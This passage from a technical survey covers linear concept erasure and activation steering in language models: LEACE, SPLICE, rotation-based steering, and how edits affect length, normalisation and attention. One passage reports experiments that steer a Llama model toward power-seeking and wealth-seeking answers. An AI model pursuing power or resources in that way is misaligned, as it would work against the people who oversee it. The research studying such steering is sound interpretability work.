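The edit reads the concept with the weights of linear discriminant analysis, C⁻¹m, but moves the activation along the mean difference m. For more than two classes, G becomes a matrix with one column per class, and

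r(h) = h − C^½ Q C^(−½) (h − μ)

where Q is the orthogonal projector onto the span of C^(−½)G. Reading from right to left, LEACE centres the activation, whitens it so that every direction has variance 1, keeps only the part that covaries with the label, returns to the original coordinates and subtracts the result. If C is not invertible, pseudo-inverses replace the inverses.

### Orthogonal and oblique projection

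LEACE's linear part satisfies P² = P but is usually not symmetric, so it is an oblique projection. This is consistent with the earlier proof that (I − P)h is the smallest possible change, because that proof required every edited activation to have a zero component along the concept direction. Linear guardedness requires only that the class averages agree, so it allows more edits.

In the two-dimensional example, with classes of equal size, an orthogonal projection sets the first coordinate to its average. LEACE sets it to the value predicted from the second coordinate, which is 0.82 times the second coordinate when both coordinates are measured from their averages. Both methods make the class averages equal, but the expected squared change is 5.75 for the orthogonal projection and 2.07 for LEACE.

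Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT embeddings of short biographies. After they erased gender, a gender classifier did no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap in how the profession classifier treated men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the erased embeddings raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but also raised the gap to 0.158. Giving men and women the same average embedding evidently does not guarantee equal treatment within each profession.

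They also erased part of speech from the input to every layer of several language models, fitting each layer's eraser with the earlier erasers already applied. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) makes the same covariance zero with an orthogonal projection.

| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
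|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The models clearly depend on something that LEACE removed, and using SAL alone would have exaggerated how much. But LEACE probably also does some unintended damage. After the edit, Pythia 12B did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, and removing part-of-speech information should not stop a model from using those frequencies.

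The choice of erasure method can also change the conclusion about where a model uses a concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did the most at layer 11.

### SPLICE: protecting a task

LEACE makes the smallest change on average, but this change may be harmful for a particular task. If most professors in a dataset are men, the gender direction overlaps with the direction for "professor", and erasing one weakens the other. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint to prevent this. With y as the task label, their method, SPLICE, finds the matrix P with the smallest expected squared change that satisfies

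P Cov(h, z) = 0 and P Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y)

For centred activations, the solution is

P = C^½ V(UᵀV)⁻¹Uᵀ C^(−½)

The columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the subspace perpendicular to the whitened concept covariance. The columns of V span the whitened task covariance and every direction perpendicular to both covariances.

When both labels are binary, LEACE and SPLICE both move the activation along m and differ only in how far. LEACE bases the distance on the concept prediction ẑ. SPLICE first subtracts the part of ẑ that the linear prediction of the task label can explain, so the movement has zero covariance with the task label. Both rescale the result so that the class averages are equal.

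This protection can require a much larger change than LEACE makes. If the two predictions have a correlation of c, SPLICE's expected squared change is 1/(1 − c²) times LEACE's, which is 1.33 times at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 times at 0.9. If the predictions are perfectly correlated, no solution exists.

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLICE at the last layer of Llama models with prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". Each profession had a stereotype score (high for "plumber") and a factual score (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). The table shows the factor by which a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so a factor of 1 means no influence.

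| Edit | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, fact | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three methods removed most of the stereotype's influence, and the factual score had the most influence after SPLICE. But SPLICE didn't preserve that influence exactly, because a model's behaviour can change even when a covariance is held fixed. The factual effect rose by about half in Llama 2 7B and fell by about a third in Llama 3 8B. Applying SPLICE to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B raised the factual effect to 78.17, five times its original value.

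SPLICE also has no advantage if the researcher retrains a linear classifier without regularisation. Holstege and colleagues prove that projections that remove the same directions then produce identical predictions, because an invertible linear map connects the projections' outputs. The choice between LEACE, SAL and SPLICE matters when the later layers stay frozen or the retraining is regularised. Even with a frozen classifier, SPLICE and LEACE had almost the same accuracy on the full set of 28 professions (81.11% and 81.07%, compared with 81.31% before erasure).

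### Erasing a concept within each task group

A concept can be hidden in the data as a whole but visible among examples with the same task label. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that erasure cannot fix both problems while keeping a linear task signal, if the concept and the task are associated. The reason is short. Suppose that within each task group, examples with and without the concept have the same average, μ₁ for one group and μ₀ for the other. Averaged over both groups, examples with and without the concept then differ by

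b(μ₁ − μ₀)

where b is the difference in how often the task label is 1 with and without the concept. This is zero only if the concept and task are unassociated or the task signal has gone. SPLICE preserves the task signal and removes the overall difference, so whenever the two labels are associated, it has to leave the concept linearly readable within at least one task group.

He and colleagues give a medical example. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the diagnosis and the tube usually occur together in X-rays. After LEACE erased the tube, an attacker trying to detect it across all the images did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was still detectable. He and colleagues propose fitting LEACE to the differences within each diagnosis instead. This recovered most of the diagnostic performance that ordinary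 LEACE had lost, and leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of ordinary LEACE's.

The same choice arises with politeness and topic. Erasing politeness within each topic would remove only the concept axis, but anyone who knows that business letters are usually polite could still guess a text's politeness from its topic.

### Spectral editing

Spectral editing of activations, which Qiu and co-workers proposed in 2024, keeps some directions and removes others. It compares a model's ordinary activations h with activations h⁺ from positive demonstrations, such as truthful answers, and h⁻ from negative ones. The two cross-covariances are

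Ω₊ = Cov(h, h⁺) and Ω₋ = Cov(h, h⁻)

Let U₊ and U₋ contain the leading left singular vectors of these matrices, which are the directions in h that covary most with each kind of demonstration. The positive projection U₊U₊ᵀh keeps the directions in U₊, and the negative projection (I − U₋U₋ᵀ)h removes those in U₋. The method combines the two results.

Truthful and untruthful answers to the same question have the same topic, so topic may well dominate both cross-covariances. The positive projection would then keep topic and the negative one would remove it, and neither would isolate truthfulness. The method also does not make the class averages equal, as LEACE does, so it cannot guarantee that a linear classifier will fail to tell the classes apart.

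### What remains after erasure

A good eraser should remove the concept and leave everything else intact, so measuring it takes more than one number. Guerner and colleagues use four scores, each of which should ideally be 1:

- **Erasure:** the share of the information about the concept that is missing from the remainder.
- **Encapsulation:** the share that the concept subspace preserves.
- **Containment:** how little else the concept subspace reveals about the next word.
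- **Stability:** the share of other information about the next word that the remainder preserves.

They treat the concept part and the remainder as independent, as though each came from a different activation, to keep correlated features from distorting these scores. In the "go" and "walk" example, the verb then no longer predicts the number, so removing the number axis counts as successful erasure.

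Guerner and colleagues tested LEACE on grammatical number, French gender and opinions in restaurant reviews, using GPT-2 and Llama 2 models. The average scores were 0.64 for erasure, 0.50 for encapsulation, 0.77 for containment and 0.83 for stability. Erasing English verb number worked better than average, scoring 0.78 on GPT-2 and 0.76 on Llama 2, and removed almost no other information. They could not tell whether the missing information was due to correlated features or to a concept that the models represent non-linearly.

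*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) measures similar properties with linear probes. Leakage is a new probe's accuracy after erasure, and retention is its accuracy inside the concept subspace. The paper also measures how well a probe can predict another concept inside the subspace and after erasure. It compares five supervised ways of estimating the subspace, using separate data to fit the subspace, train the probe and test it. Separate data matters because LEACE's guarantee covers only the data used to fit it. The table shows leakage for text in BERT and speech in HuBERT.

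| Concept | No erasure | Classifier weights removed | LEACE | Most common class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BERT | 99.1% | 98.7% | 58.6% | 53.5% |
| Profession, BERT | 74.7% | 63.8% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Speech sounds, HuBERT | 87.8% | 85.6% | 29.6% | 7.8% |
| Speaker, HuBERT | 79.9% | 63.0% | 54.4% | 2.7% |

LEACE did far better than removing a classifier's weights, but on the speech model it left much of the concept readable. Removing the covariance directions orthogonally, as SAL does, gave leakage within 0.1 percentage points of LEACE's, as expected from Holstege and colleagues' theorem.

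The classifier's subspace and LEACE's both retained gender with 99.3% accuracy, although their leakage was very different. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that several different subspaces can represent the same concept. LEACE's formula suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of this result. LEACE measures the concept with the weights of discriminant analysis, and its retention was within 0.1 points of discriminant analysis's on all four concepts. The two subspaces may therefore contain much the same information and differ mainly in what removing them deletes.

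Speaker identity was difficult to remove partly because the 40 speakers used to fit the eraser were not the 40 in the test. Fitting LEACE on 1,172 speakers, while still removing 40 dimensions, reduced leakage to 39.7%. Removing 500 of the 768 dimensions reduced leakage to 6.9% but raised the error rate for speech sounds from 12.2% to 17.1%. With 700 dimensions removed, leakage was 3.7%, but the error rate had tripled to 36.6%.

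### How later training restores the concept

Projection removes information at one point in a network. If training continues with the projection in place, the earlier layers can learn to represent the concept in another direction. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, analyse this in a two-layer linear model. An encoder matrix B turns the input x into an activation, a fixed projection N = I − P removes the concept, and a final layer with weights w makes the prediction:

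ŷ = wᵀNBx

Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to ŷ. Column b of the encoder represents the unwanted feature x_u. Under gradient descent, it changes at the rate

db/dt = −Nw · E[δx_u]

Multiplying both sides by P gives zero, because PN = 0. The old representation in the removed subspace therefore does not change, while a new one grows along Nw, the direction the final layer already uses. With squared loss, E[δx_u] starts at −β, where β is the weight of x_u in the best linear predictor for the task. For example, if the removed direction is (1, 0), w = (0.6, 0.8) and β = 0.5, the new representation grows along (0, 1) at an initial rate of 0.4. No new representation starts to grow if the concept does not help with the task, so projection is least stable when the concept is most useful.

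Fel and colleagues tried refitting the projection during training in a small residual network, with one random seed. When they refitted it at intervals of 20 steps or more, the network rebuilt a linear representation of the unwanted feature between refits, and a linear probe predicted the feature with an R² of at least 0.90. Because this new representation shared directions with useful features, erasing it again reduced accuracy to about 50%, below the 65% achievable without the unwanted feature.

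When they refitted the erasure every 10 steps or fewer, the linear probe recovered almost none of the unwanted feature, with an R² of at most 0.014. But the network still used the feature, and a non-linear probe recovered it with an R² of 0.99. Accuracy after another erasure was 80%, close to the best possible 80.6%. The network had learned to represent roughly the product of the unwanted feature and a useful one. Such a product can have zero covariance with the unwanted feature, so linear erasure does not remove it.

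Something similar happened in DINOv2, a much larger image model, when Fel and colleagues trained it to classify birds while LEACE erased background information at layer 9. A retrained linear probe at that layer distinguished land from water backgrounds with an AUROC of only 0.59, but a non-linear probe scored above 0.98. LEACE had made the average activations for the two backgrounds equal, but their covariances still differed. Within two more layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

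## What edits do to length and angle

Adding or removing a concept also changes an activation's length and its angles with other directions. Later layers respond to these changes, so an edit can do damage even if it moves the concept coordinate as intended.

### The length after each edit

When a projector P removes a subspace, the removed part Ph and the remainder (I − P)h are perpendicular, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

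‖(I − P)h‖² = ‖h‖² − ‖Ph‖²

For example, h = (3, 4, 12) has length 13. Setting the second coordinate to zero gives (3, 0, 12), with length √153, or 12.37. Multiplying by 13/12.37 = 1.051 restores the length and gives (3.15, 0, 12.61), but it also makes the other two coordinates 5.1% larger, when the edit was supposed to leave them unchanged.

Setting Ph to zero while keeping (I − P)h the same always shortens h, unless Ph was already zero. The loss of length is usually small for a random subspace with few dimensions, but it can be much larger if the subspace contains a direction close to the average activation.

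Now suppose v is a unit vector whose cosine with h is c. Contrastive covariance steering adds β‖h‖v, which multiplies the length by

√(1 + 2βc + β²)

and changes the cosine with v from c to (c + β)/√(1 + 2βc + β²). If h starts perpendicular to v, β = 0.5 makes it 12% longer and turns it 27 degrees towards v. If h points partly away from v, adding v shortens it at first. With c = −0.6, a strength of 0.6 removes the component along v and leaves 80% of the length. A strength of 1.2 restores the original length with a cosine of +0.6.

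As β grows, the cosine approaches 1 and the original activation hardly affects the direction. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves, for a simplified model whose vocabulary divides into separate concepts, that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as the strength increases. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it, so a range of strengths may favour the concept before the output collapses onto a few tokens. The peak also depends on the context, which is a reason to adapt the strength to each prompt. Experiments on eleven language models supported these predictions.

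### Layer normalisation and the residual sum

Most current language models normalise the activation before each attention module and MLP. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the two usual formulas:

LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − h̄)/√(σ² + ε) + b

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h/RMS(h), where RMS(h) = ‖h‖/√d

Here h̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of the d coordinates of h, and ε is a tiny constant. The model learns the vectors g and b, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting h̄ is a projection that removes the component of h along (1, 1, …, 1). Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which rescales h without subtracting the mean.

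RMSNorm gives the same output if h is multiplied by any positive number. The next module therefore receives the same input whether the researcher leaves the edited vector at (3, 0, 12) or restores its length, giving (3.15, 0, 12.61). Without g, that input is (0.42, 0, 1.68), compared with (0.40, 0.53, 1.60) before the edit, so its first and third coordinates grow by 5.1%.

The residual sum, however, uses the activation as it was before normalisation, so the activation's length determines how far a module's output can turn it. An update of length 5, perpendicular to the activation, turns an activation of length 13 by 21 degrees but one of length 26 by only 11. Lengthening an activation therefore makes later updates turn it less, and shortening it has the opposite effect. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that a module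 cannot adjust for this, because normalisation removes the length from its input.

Activations also tend to get longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a short derivation. If L layers each add an independent random vector of length 1, the dot products of different vectors average to zero, so the expected squared length is L and the length is about √L. A steering vector of length 1 is half as long as the activation after four layers and an eighth as long after 64. Growth is faster if the updates point in similar directions. In Figliolia and Millidge's experiments, ordinary activations became up to 120 times longer than those in a design that tracks length separately and makes each layer mainly rotate the activation.

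The size of the updates relative to the activation also changes with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B this ratio drops sharply near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers. Layers therefore add less new material, relative to the activation, after an edit in the second half of that model.

Adding a vector of fixed length can thus overwhelm the activation in one place and barely change it in another. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reports that the lengths of raw steering vectors vary more than 100-fold between layers. It therefore measures steering strength in standard deviations of the activations along the steering direction, recalculated for each layer, model and task. Contrastive covariance steering scales by ‖h‖ instead. The two scales can differ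 greatly. If activations of length 100 have a standard deviation of 2 along v, one standard deviation corresponds to β = 0.02.

An edit's effect over many layers is harder to predict. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) notes that normalisation weakens a disturbance of fixed size more when the activation is longer, while any later linear map can amplify it. The theory does not determine which effect is larger. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) measured how activations changed after a steering vector was added. Over later layers, the cosine between the edited and unedited activations returned towards 1, and the difference between them along the added direction decayed exponentially. Longer activations could explain the change in the cosine but not the decay, because the added vector stays in the residual sum unless later modules write in the opposite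 direction. The later layers therefore seem to cancel part of the edit.

Normalisation can also weaken an edit immediately. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, steering vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 worked less well than those trained at neighbouring layers. Inserting the vector just after layer 25's input normalisation, instead of before it, removed most of the difference.

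### Rotation in a plane

Rotation changes an activation's direction without changing its length. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) rotates activations in a fixed plane defined by two perpendicular unit vectors. The first, b₁, is the concept direction, chosen from mean differences computed throughout the network. The second, b₂, is the first principal component of these mean differences, adjusted to be perpendicular to b₁.

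Let B have columns b₁ and b₂, and let P = BBᵀ. Rotating by an angle φ means multiplying h by

R = I − P + BR_φBᵀ

where R_φ is the 2 × 2 rotation matrix with rows (cos φ, −sin φ) and (sin φ, cos φ). *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) proves that this preserves length. The matrix R leaves (I − P)h alone and turns the two coordinates Bᵀh within the plane. The two parts remain perpendicular, and R_φ does not change the length of a two-dimensional vector, so

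‖Rh‖² = ‖(I − P)h‖² + ‖R_φBᵀh‖² = ‖(I − P)h‖² + ‖Bᵀh‖² = ‖h‖²

Angular Steering normally uses a different version, which moves every activation to the same angle θ within the plane:

h′ = (I − P)h + ‖Ph‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

For h = (3, 4, 12) again, with the second axis as b₁ and the first as b₂, the part in the plane is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Setting θ to 90 degrees gives (5, 0, 12), so the concept coordinate is zero and the length is still 13, but the first coordinate has risen from 3 to 5. Rotation still can't preserve both the length and all the other coordinates. It confines the side effect to b₂, which is a problem if b₂ happens to be topic.

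The target-angle formula preserves length, although Dang and Ngo say it does not. Their proof sets θ = 0 and shows that the output differs from the input, which doesn't mean that the lengths differ. In the example, θ = 0 gives (0, 5, 12), whose length is also 13, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the same length for every θ.

The target-angle version, however, discards the activation's original angle within the plane. At θ = 90 degrees, for example, (3, 4, 12) and (−3, 4, 12) both become (5, 0, 12). Turning every activation by the same φ discards nothing, because the turn can be reversed. Selective Steering uses this reversible version, and only at layers where the average activations with and without the concept have opposite signs along the concept direction. Vu and Nguyen also offer a version that rotates an activation only if it has a positive component along the concept direction.

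Vu and Nguyen show that addition and removal are also rotations once the original length is restored. Removal turns h until it is perpendicular to v, and addition turns it towards v by less than 180 degrees. Both rotations are in the plane that contains h and v, so the plane varies between activations. Rotating in a fixed plane generally gives a different result, as with (5, 0, 12) and (3.15, 0, 12.61).

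The effect of changing a vector's length also depends on where the edit takes place. Angular Steering rotates the output of each normalisation step, which is the next module's input, so a change in length there would affect that module directly. Each attention score is a dot product of two vectors computed from the module's input. Ignoring bias terms, doubling every input would therefore quadruple the scores and concentrate attention on fewer tokens. A change in length before RMSNorm would matter only through the residual sum.

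### Separating angle from length

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether it is safest to preserve length exactly, as it would seem to be if length carried no useful information. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and steered truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, the last with two datasets of film reviews. They always steered along the mean difference, three quarters of the way through the network.

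They first measured how much lengths vary by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. The table shows the results for five of the seven models, averaged over ten collections of text.

| Variation in length | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base model | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
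| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |

The figures for all prompt tokens are high because activation length varies with token position. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token's activation can be disproportionately long. Gemma differs from the other models even at the last token. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this to the extra normalisation Gemma applies to each module's output.

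They then trained linear probes to detect the concepts from the raw activation, from the activation scaled to length one, and from the length alone. Averaged over all 28 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was 81.4%, 81.4% and 51.9%, respectively. Scaling never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points, and the probes trained on length alone never reached 58% accuracy.

For most of the models, this is a fairly weak test of whether length matters, because their activations vary in length by only 6 to 9% and scaling hardly changes them relative to one another. Gemma is a better test because its activations varied much more in length. Direction alone still did about as well as the raw activation, although Gemma's probes were the least accurate, at 58 to 75% on raw activations.

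Next came the steering methods. Suppose each activation should reach a chosen cosine γ with the concept direction v. If its current cosine is c, adding β‖h‖v reaches the target when

β = γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c

Adding a multiple of v to an activation doesn't change the part perpendicular to v, so moving the activation's cosine with v from c to γ multiplies its length by √(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²). For an activation that starts perpendicular to v, the factor is 1.05 at γ = 0.3, 1.15 at 0.5 and 1.40 at 0.7. Rotating the same activation to γ = 0.7 keeps its length fixed, so the part perpendicular to v shrinks to 71% of its original size.

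The two methods give the same direction and differ only in length. At small γ they performed about equally well. At large γ, rotation damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text and its answers to general knowledge questions far more than the other method did.

To isolate the effect of length, Aparin and Gaintseva multiplied the rotated activations by a constant between 0.9 and 1.2. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, relative to the unsteered model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

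| Target cosine γ | Length × 0.9 | × 1.0 | × 1.1 | × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At γ = 0.7, making activations 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of 1.8, but perplexity was still 83.5 times normal, which makes the model useless. Steering success hardly changed, rising from 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points above the unsteered model. At γ = 0.3, which steered slightly better (6.0 points), the extra length made almost no difference. Length therefore mattered most at impractical strengths. The largest model was more sensitive to length, with its perplexity falling from 1.96 to 1.78 times normal at γ = 0.3.

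Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has less capacity left for other information. RMSNorm removes the difference in length from the next module's input, so this effect must come through the residual sum. Addition leaves the rest of the activation at its original size, whereas rotation shrinks it relative to the updates that later layers add. This explanation seems plausible, but the study did not test it.

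### What a fixed length does not protect

Edits that preserve an activation's length can still differ in how much they raise perplexity. Aparin and Gaintseva compared two such edits. One adds the same vector to every activation and then restores each activation's original length. The other rotates every activation by the same angle. They set both to reach the same average cosine with the concept direction. At high strengths, the fixed-angle rotation led to much higher perplexity.

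Adding a fixed vector turns long activations less than short ones, while rotating by a fixed angle turns all of them equally. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 turns an activation of length 10 by 45 degrees, but one of length 1,000 by only 0.6 degrees. Addition therefore leaves very long activations, such as those of the first token, almost unchanged, but rotation does not. This may partly explain the gap in perplexity, since attention heads in many models rely on the first token as a default target.

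Restoring the length made little difference when the same vector was added to every token. This is hard to reconcile with the large effect of length when each token had to reach a set cosine, and the study doesn't explain the difference.

A further test kept the activation's length and its cosine with the concept direction fixed, and tilted only the rest of the activation. A tilt of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, raised perplexity by 22 to 23%. Tilting towards high-variance principal components did more damage than tilting in random directions, although there were only two runs of each kind.

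Edits that preserve length need less tuning, because an angle means the same thing whether a layer's activations are short or long. When made after normalisation, they also leave the scale of a module's input unchanged. But they do not keep the rest of the activation intact, and at high strengths preserving length can make the damage worse. The study steered at one layer per model, so the best balance between angle and length may differ at other layers.

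### Mean, covariance and attention

Length belongs to a single activation. An edit also changes the statistics of a whole set of activations, and each type of edit preserves something different. With μ and C as the mean and covariance before the edit, the results are:

| Edit | Individual lengths | New mean | New covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector a | Change | μ + a | C |
| Remove a subspace | Fall or stay the same | (I − P)μ | (I − P)C(I − P) |
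| Set the subspace to its average | Change | μ | (I − P)C(I − P) |
| Rotate by R | Stay the same | Rμ | RCRᵀ |

Rotating the toy model's target data by 90 degrees in the plane of topic and politeness preserves every length but swaps the two variances, so politeness then varies more than topic. Other methods preserve only selected relationships. SPLICE, for example, preserves the covariance between activations and a task label.

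An edit may also need to preserve the attention pattern, which determines what information each token receives from the others. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, study this for edits to attention queries. In each attention head, a token has a query q, and every token it can attend to has a key k_j. The head computes the scores qᵀk_j/√d′, where d′ is the number of dimensions in the head, and a softmax function turns them into weights that add up to one. Adding λr to the query changes score j by

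λrᵀk_j/√d′

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output. Adding r to the query therefore leaves the attention weights unchanged if and only if r is perpendicular to every difference between keys. With keys (1, 0) and (1, 2), adding (1, 0) to the query raises both scores equally, so the weights stay the same. Adding (0, 1) raises only the second key's score, which shifts attention toward that key.

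Complete protection would defeat the purpose, because a query affects the model only through attention. Luo and colleagues tried an approximate version that removes the leading principal components of the keys from r. Removing components with only 20% of the variance already eliminated most of the steering effect. They therefore protect only part of the attention pattern:

1. For each head, find the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the attention on ordinary tasks. These are the focus tokens, and the rest are the tail.
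2. Collect the differences Δk between focus keys and tail keys, and average ΔkΔkᵀ.
3. Find the top eigenvectors of this matrix, enough to cover 90% of the sum of its eigenvalues, and project them out of r.
4. Apply the projection only in the 20% of heads where r would disturb these differences most for its length.

The method, called key-orthogonal projection, does not subtract the average difference in step 2, which avoids the centring trap described earlier.

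The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model scored the first three behaviours from 1 to 4. The other scores are percentages, except for TruthfulQA, where the score combines two percentages.

| Measure | No steering | Query steering | With key-orthogonal projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.71 | 2.06 | 2.10 |
| Corrigibility | 1.94 | 3.22 | 3.19 |
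| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Science questions | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Common sense | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| Mathematics | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

The projection kept nearly all the steering effect and prevented most of the damage to the model's abilities. The average of the four ability scores was 59.6 without steering, 26.6 with query steering and 55.5 with the projection. Switching off steering in the riskiest heads was less effective than the projection. Angular Steering averaged 49.7 on the same abilities but steered less strongly than either query method.

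Luo and colleagues chose the steering strength only for its effect on behaviour, so their results probably exaggerate how much damage query steering must do. However, the projection also preserved abilities better across the range of strengths they tested. In one example of what lost attention can look like, the model was steered towards power-seeking and wrote that a mathematics problem did not give the price of a pizza, although it did. With the projection, the model solved the problem and still showed the power-seeking behaviour.

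The projection helped more as the text got longer. In a test of one formatting task on one model, Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answers in quotation marks while it searched for a fact hidden in a long passage. At 1,000 tokens, both query methods found the fact more than 99% of the time. At 16,000 tokens, query steering found it 72.6% of the time and used the quotation marks in 36.4% of answers. With the projection, these figures were 88.2% and 71.6%.

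Adding a vector to the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and MLP inputs together, so keeping r perpendicular to the differences between keys would no longer guarantee the same attention pattern.

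## Testing whether a subspace carries the concept

To show that a model uses a subspace, a researcher has to change the activation within it and see what happens to the output. The strength of the evidence depends on what the researcher compares the result with.

### Readable but unused

Suppose a concept raises one coordinate of an activation by 10 and another by 1, both coordinates are equally noisy, and the next layer uses only the second. PCA and a linear probe will both give more weight to the first coordinate, even though deleting it would have no effect.

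In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 activations and then multiplies them by a matrix that returns only 768 numbers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that at least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's activation space therefore have no effect on its output. A probe could read a concept perfectly from those dimensions even though the rest of the model cannot use them.

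### Four interventions and their controls

Let W and P = WWᵀ describe the subspace as before. Let h be the activation in the current run and g the activation from a run on another input.

| Intervention | New activation | What a positive result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | (I − P)h | The model needs something in the subspace |
| Keep only | Ph | The subspace contains enough for the task |
| Patch | h + P(g − h) | The subspace carries what differs between the inputs |
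| Transfer | h + W_t Q W_sᵀ(g_a − g_b) | The subspace works the same way in a new context |

Transfer takes the difference between inputs a and b in a source context, with basis W_s, and adds it in a target context, with basis W_t. The rotation Q, fitted on other examples, matches the axes of the two bases. If the model stores the same information in two places, ablating one copy may change very little, so a negative result can be misleading.

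All four interventions need random subspaces with the same k as a control, but these usually produce much smaller edits than the concept subspace does. A random 73-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains on average 1.8% of a vector's squared length. If the concept subspace contains half of the squared length of g − h, patching it moves the activation about 5.3 times as far as patching the random one. A second control should therefore use random edits scaled up to the same length. A high-variance subspace from an unrelated task is an even harder comparison.

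### A subspace shared by 42 layers

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies all four interventions to in-context learning, in which a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. In the main task, the prompt pairs descriptions of objects with their names, then gives a new description, such as "dried grape", and the model has to name the object. With 24 examples, Llama-3.1 70B was right 88% of the time.

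They used generalised canonical correlation analysis to look for a subspace in layers 38 to 79. This method finds a projection for each layer that gives each object nearly the same coordinates in every layer. To choose the number of components, k, they shuffled the objects separately in each layer 500 times and kept the components that scored above the 95th percentile of the shuffled data. The median k was 1,180, out of 8,192 dimensions.

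The patching test replaced part of the prompt with mismatched text and restored only the subspace from the original run. The table shows how much of the correct word's lost log-probability this recovered at the best layer.

| Mismatched part of the prompt | Recovery | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the examples | 90.9% | About 40 |
| Words in the examples | 87.8% | About 40 |
| Description of the object to name | 98.2% | About 42 |

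Keeping only the subspace preserved nearly all of the model's performance at most layers, while random subspaces with the same k recovered much less. Ablating the subspace lowered the log-probability of the correct word by more than 1 at the most affected layers, leaving the word with less than 37% of its original probability. Performance still did not collapse, which Xu and colleagues attribute to redundancy. They edited only the final token, so later layers may have recovered the information by attending to the description again.

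The transfer test takes the difference between two objects under one set of examples and adds it under another. At layer 44, this changed the log odds between the two words by 17.1, almost as much as patching within the same context.

However, the subspace is large. The data contain one activation for each of 1,854 objects, so after centring they span at most 1,853 dimensions, and the subspace's 1,180 dimensions are almost two thirds of that maximum. It distinguishes objects from one another, which makes it much less specific than a subspace for politeness would have to be. The random subspaces also matched it only in k, not in the size of the edit.

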